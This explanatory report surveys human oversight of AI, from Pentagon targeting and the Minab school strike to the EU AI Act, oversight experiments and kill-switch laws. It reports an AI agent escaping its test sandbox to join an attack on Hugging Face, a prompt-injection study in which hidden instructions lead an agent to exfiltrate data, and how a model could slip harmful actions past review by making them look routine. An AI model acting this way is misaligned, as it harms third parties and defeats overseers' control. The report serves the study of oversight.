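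Other Pentagon plans suggest a smaller role for people. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting doctrine approved in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and says that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is a stricter standard than the directive sets. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

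A Senate committee has voted to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. That would stop a defence secretary from dropping the phrase. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not describe what this judgment would look like.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

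The Patriot air-defence system is a good test of human supervision because it works quickly. Its radar tracks objects in the air and its computer classifies them. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radar missile. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft. It also had no link to the wider air-defence network, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

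On 2 April another Patriot computer misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, a commander then ordered the launchers made ready. The crew obeyed, apparently without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would fire at once.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later pointed out how rare real targets had been. Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks during the war, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If each sortie had passed a Patriot radar once and the computer had mistaken one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, crews would have seen 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82% of their warnings would have been wrong. Yet the army had trained them to trust the computer. The board recommended giving operators more control.

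Patriot fits the directive's exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases, so even today's senior review would probably not cover it. The exemption has a sound reason, since a crew that had to approve every shot might be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles. But the same lack of time makes it hard for a supervisor to correct a mistake.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The missiles were not autonomous weapons. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children, according to Wan and colleagues. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, which put the number of children killed at 123.

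The site of the Minab school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images going back almost a decade showed that it had changed, and by the time of the strike it had its own walls, entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

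Planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps to select and rank targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier wars, but much of the work took minutes with Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Even if 99.5% of the files on those targets had been accurate, five would have been wrong.

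Some staff at US Central Command showed a form of automation bias by expecting Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

None of this shows that AI chose the school at Minab, and people kept the final say over targets. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Outdated records have led to similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American databases still placed at its previous address. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the attack went ahead. At Minab, AI probably made this kind of error harder to catch, because it sped up the work and gave staff a reason to think the records had already been checked.

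A rule that a human must approve each strike would not have saved the school, since people approved the strike that hit it. Directive 3000.09 would not have helped either, because it does not apply to non-weapon systems such as planning software. A more specific rule might have worked, such as one requiring someone to confirm a building's current use from recent images. Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly found some anomalies.

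The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. Its report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The day before the Minab strike, the Pentagon punished Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, for insisting on limits to the military's use of its Claude models. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

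Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. A source close to the company said the models behave unpredictably in new situations, which could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, so the disagreement was more about who should set the limit than about the weapons themselves.

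On 27 February Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that stops military contractors from using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon shared the company's principles on human oversight of weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation*.

Anthropic sued in two courts over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The government argued that the company might disable or alter its model during a military operation if it thought the military was crossing its "red lines" (Dawn, *Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military, US govt says*). In late August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*, 2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in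 Washington found "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic began weighing its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

Trump's June order also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz note that many people see this requirement as a response to Anthropic.

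A supplier can set a limit much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, but the limit has little effect if the customer can turn to a competitor. Anthropic did have some leverage, since the military reportedly went on using Claude in the Iran war after the ban, including to identify targets. That use also illustrates another weakness, which is that a company that cannot observe classified operations has trouble checking whether the military is keeping to its terms. The government's objection also has some force, because few armed forces would want a private company to be able to switch off their software during a battle.

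### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 agreement has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, as in the talks on biological weapons. Even so, they agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before they were widely used, but few armed forces thought they needed such weapons.

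Most governments want rules on autonomous weapons. In 2023, the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to express concern about them. In 2024, it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). None of these votes is legally binding, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

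They will miss that date because the CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November, decided to spend two more years developing an instrument. The experts who draft it will also recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and seven, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports.

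This is still some progress, since the earlier mandate was to work out what an instrument might contain. The experts had agreed on possible elements before the conference. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. But compliance would be hard to check, as with the nuclear pledges, because the same drone can wait for approval or attack by itself, depending on its software.

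### The ban on cluster munitions

Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states should stop waiting for consensus and write their own treaty, as they did for cluster munitions. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. After talks in the CCW stalled, a group of states led by Norway began a separate process in 2007. The participants committed to a ban before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. They adopted the treaty in May 2008.

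Wan and colleagues count 111 states that have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions. By the end of 2023, these states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, almost 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million small bombs. The treaty may also have influenced countries outside it. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, partly because of the political climate.

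The United States, Russia and China never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania, which feared a Russian attack, left the treaty in March 2025. The ban has therefore been weakest where governments thought they might need the weapons.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop its members from buying these weapons and make using them more embarrassing for non-members. But its members would have fewer weapons to destroy, because the leading developers would probably not join.

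### What Trump and Xi agreed

The leaders of the two largest military powers, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

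China's account is more general and does not mention military decisions. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The understanding is broader than the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much less precise.

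Bessent's description leaves it unclear whether the understanding covers every military decision or only major ones. He did not say what counts as major or what a person has to do to be "involved". A general who orders an offensive and then lets drones choose every target has arguably complied. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. The Minab strike would have met the standard Bessent described, since people ordered the campaign and had the final say over its targets.

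## Human oversight of civilian AI in law and in experiments

The European Union's AI Act is more specific than the military pledges about what a person in charge of an AI system must be able to do. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including some that help run power grids and road traffic, but not to military ones. Researchers have tested whether people can do what the law requires in hundreds of experiments.

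### What Article 14 requires

The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, lists what those people must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
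- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A human on the loop can be enough, because nobody has to approve each action. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the system's operator, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Lawmakers can waive the double check for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. That is a large exception, since a false match in police work can lead to an arrest.

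### Which systems it covers, and when

Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check. Others qualify because their purpose falls within one of eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists the areas in *High-risk AI systems*.

For infrastructure such as roads, water, gas and electricity, only "safety components" are covered. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists as examples software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic and software that looks for anomalies in a power grid to support decisions about shutting parts of it down. The Commission excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the grid because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could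 affect the grid's stability. But if operators trust a wrong forecast, it could contribute to a blackout just as a wrong command could.

Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. It was due to take effect for the eight areas on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days before that date, mainly because technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which now depends on the purpose the supplier gives the system.

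### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents and argued that most people cannot do the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies can do harm by assuming that people can, because an agency can then adopt a faulty algorithm believing it has acted responsibly, and blame a junior employee when the algorithm fails.

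Green gives examples of people wrongly accepting an algorithm's output and wrongly overruling it. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and are often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same risk score. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about a risk score used in sentencing but allowed it because judges could overrule it. Green replies that if a court doesn't trust a score on its own, a judge's power to overrule it gives the court little reason to trust it.

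The AI Act avoids part of this problem. Some older laws restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can escape them by adding a person to rubber-stamp the result. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that adding a person does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The system must also meet separate requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, which leaves the overseer to handle the remaining risks. The duty to stay aware of automation bias is less reassuring, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

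People do sometimes catch errors. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistakes by an algorithm that screened families. He would keep oversight, but require agencies to publish evidence that their form of it works, and get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. That is sensible, and there is now much more evidence to draw on than when he wrote.

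### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes results from different tasks comparable. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

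The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46. When the AI was, adding a person made it worse by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe had both outcomes, with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
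| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while those who are bad at the task do so at the wrong times.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found similar results. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will more often lower average performance.

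Safety rules exist mainly to prevent serious failures, though, rather than to improve average performance. An overseer who wrongly rejects some good recommendations is still worth having if they stop the one that would black out a city. Judging this kind of oversight requires looking at what people do when the system's recommendation is wrong.

### Automation bias and lost skill

Linda Skitka and colleagues tested how well people catch a computer's mistakes in a flight simulator in 1999. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

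Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

People may also lose the skill they need to notice a mistake. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. *AI Agents Push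 Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the same thing will happen to people who oversee AI agents, because overseeing wears down the abilities it requires.

### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent can act as well as advise, and a harmful action can look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

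The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
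| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, though the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven, or 68% if we exclude a call to the airport that most people were happy to allow.

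A second group in Yan's study worked with an AI model that let routine actions through and referred the rest to them. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and people approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask each time, and they usually agreed when it did. All three groups felt similarly in control.

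Programmers did no better with errors that were hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. They knew that the checks covered only the basics, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but alertness seems to fade quickly.

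Better displays can also backfire. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed one that helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing what AI agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent failures and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

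### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person reviews each one for 30 seconds, roughly the time reviewers needed with the fuller displays in Hossain's experiment. The review takes 83 hours a day, which would require more than ten people working eight hours without a break. If one action a day is disastrous and the reviewers catch 90% of these, one gets through about every ten days. The chance that none gets through in a month is 4%.

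Catching 90% is optimistic. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers caught 76% with the best display, which would let a disaster through every four days, and 45% with the plainest, which would let one through about every two days. With the best display, they also refused 14% of harmless requests, which would be about 1,400 actions a day in this example.

Those reviewers also had an easier task, because half of the requests they saw were harmful. In the example, only one request in 10,000 is harmful, and people are worse at spotting rare things. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

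A second reviewer who also caught 90% would cut the rate to one disaster every 100 days, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. If both read the same misleading summary, they will often make the same mistake.

A company can instead use software to select the actions that a person should review. Microsoft has argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If the software sent 1% of the 10,000 actions to one reviewer, that person could spend five minutes on each in a little over eight hours. But the software will miss some dangerous actions too. If it sends 95% of the dangerous actions to the reviewer, the reviewer has to catch almost 95% of those for the company to stop 90% of all dangerous actions. The software also gives an attacker or a misaligned model a new way to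 avoid human review, which is to make a harmful action look routine.

### The collision at Überlingen

Human reviewers can also cause a mistake by intervening, as well as fail to stop one. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were flying towards the same point above Überlingen in southern Germany, at the same altitude. Both had a collision-avoidance system, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

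A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system directed them to climb, but they followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, descended as their own system directed, and the two planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. If both crews had followed the automatic instructions, the planes would have missed each other.

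The controller was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment. He also could not see what the onboard systems had advised. He therefore had less time and worse information than the systems he contradicted. A controller's mistake had led to a similar conflict over Japan in 2001, when two airliners with 677 people on board narrowly missed each other. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller disagrees.

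In other accidents, the opposite rule would have been right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots were right to fight the software but could not regain control. Whether the human or the system should have the final say depends on which has better information, and people need to settle that before an emergency. Article 14 guarantees overseers the power to override a system, but they also need to know when not to use it.

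### When oversight helps

Oversight helps most when the overseer has enough time, independent information, real authority and few decisions to make. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the fault, but nobody can do this kind of checking in seconds. A grid operator can take that long over a maintenance plan, but not over a fault that will spread within a second.

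Independent information comes from a source other than the system under review. Hossain's best display drew on records from separate monitoring software, which did not use the agent's own account of its actions. When the researchers tested that software without people, it detected 89% of violations. When they let it block actions automatically, the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent fell from 43% to 5%. Software may protect people better than a human reviewer can when they can write a rule precisely enough for it to enforce.

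An overseer's authority includes being able to refuse without being penalised. An employee whose manager counts approvals per hour can stop the system but has little reason to. Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* add that overseers need enough training to recognise when something is wrong.

The number of decisions reviewers must make depends partly on design. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and working out a plan with it. One careful decision about a plan can replace dozens about individual steps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also recommends making actions reversible, so that people can undo a mistake they did not catch. Reviewers could then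 save their attention for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous file or cutting power to a hospital.

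## Kill-switch requirements in finance and for AI

If nobody catches a harmful action in review, the remaining safeguard is to stop the system. European Union law has required trading firms to be able to do this since January 2018. Their algorithms send orders far faster than people can check them, so each firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and trader responsible, according to *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the British copy of the rule. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers kill functionality essential when an algorithm misbehaves, but does not require a single button for everything.

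*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which Britain's FCA reproduces in its handbook, requires exchanges to have their own kill function. They must be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks and is technically unable to do it itself, or after the exchange or a regulator has imposed a suspension. A firm whose own switch fails has this backup because every order has to pass through an exchange, but neither switch can undo a completed trade.

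### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American broker Knight Capital had no such switch on 1 August 2012, when it began using new trading software. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an obsolete program, which kept sending orders without recording that earlier ones had gone through. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. It lost more than $460 million.

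Knight's staff could have prevented this. The US markets regulator, the SEC, found that an internal system had sent them 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff searched for the fault while the system kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse by activating the old program there too. Knight also had a tool that tracked its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the tool could not stop orders when the firm passed its limits.

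American law already required brokers to have controls against such errors. The SEC had adopted the rule in 2010 but, according to Courthouse News, first enforced it in Knight's case. Knight paid a $12 million fine. Investors had to rescue the firm, which merged with a rival the following year.

### What limits and halts have achieved since

A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows how automatic limits and a manual stop can work together. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe, less than 1% of that amount, before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators still fined the bank about £62 million, partly because the trader had been able to dismiss a long list of warnings without reading it all.

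American exchanges can also halt all share trading at once. They do so for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. Trading stopped four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, and a review by the exchanges and other firms found that the halts had worked as intended. The halts gave people time to think but did not remove the reason for selling, and on 16 March the index ended the day 12% down despite the pause.

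China's stock market circuit breaker lasted less than a week. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before trading halted. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators scrapped the system that evening.

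### What AI laws and promises require

No AI law in force in the United States or the EU requires developers of frontier models to keep a switch as complete as the one trading firms need. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to stop the training and every copy under their control, which the bill called a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out expensive models regardless of how people used them. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents but does not require a switch.

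In May 2024, 16 AI companies made a commitment at a summit in Seoul that newspapers described as a kill switch. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies did not promise to build a way to stop a model already in use, and nobody can enforce the commitment.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must someone keep a switch? | Can a government order a stop? |
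|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | No | No |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Developers, for copies they control | Only by going to court |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force | No | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Not expressly | Yes, by having a model withdrawn from the EU market |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | In a House committee | Developers | Yes, after an incident |
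| Amendments to Britain's cyber security bill (2026) | Rejected by the government | Data centres, in one version | Yes |

The EU's power is the strongest in force. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal or recall would remove the model from the European market but would not stop its developer from running it elsewhere. This power is separate from the stop button that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

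The American bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), goes further. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from answering requests and shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after an incident, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people. The company could appeal, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

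A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but only 15% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, so the government would not get its own kill switch.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might settle for meeting the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His second point is weaker, because a company can exceed a minimum, and one with no switch has nothing to compete with. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's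 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, its sponsor, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. A rival bill, the *Frontier Act* (2026), counts loss of control as a critical safety incident but concentrates on transparency, audits and reporting.

In May 2026, British MPs proposed a broader power that would have let ministers shut down data centres as well as AI systems. Data centres would also have been required to hold regular emergency drills, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. The government did not endorse the plan, and it later rejected a similar proposal in the House of Lords, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*).

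### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government showed in June that it could take a model out of use without a kill-switch law. In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs, from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

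Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon had reported it, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

The department lifted the ban on 30 June after Anthropic promised to address the security risks, and customers began to get access back the next day. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026) notes that the episode raised legal questions about using export controls to regulate access to a model.

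The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to both models and chose to obey. But it was an easy test, because nobody had to detect a malfunction, the models did not resist, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. The order also stopped short of a full shutdown, since it did not bar American employees from using either model. Although the restriction was aimed at foreigners, it cut off Americans too, which shows how blunt a hurried order can be.

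### The break-in of July 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a much harder test, because OpenAI did not know anything was wrong. Its agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

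| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main phase of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is safe |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and blocks the test |
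| 23 | Staff report that they have shut down the main model and its close relatives |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |
| 29 | Staff shut down one more version that they had missed |

Eleven days passed before OpenAI received an alert that it acted on, and it took another ten to shut down the last version it found. The peak of the attack had ended six days before the alert. OpenAI acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. Knight's 97 emails were similar early signals.

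The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI had never offered the main model to customers. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents attacked another company. Even if that argument succeeded, the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If OpenAI learned of the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version.

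OpenAI has since made stopping much faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At Knight's rate of loss, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million instead of $460 million. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so a faster switch would not have shortened the 11 days before the alert.

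### Noticing, deciding and paying for the stop

A kill switch therefore depends first on detection, which costs money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to monitor less, especially after a long period without incidents.

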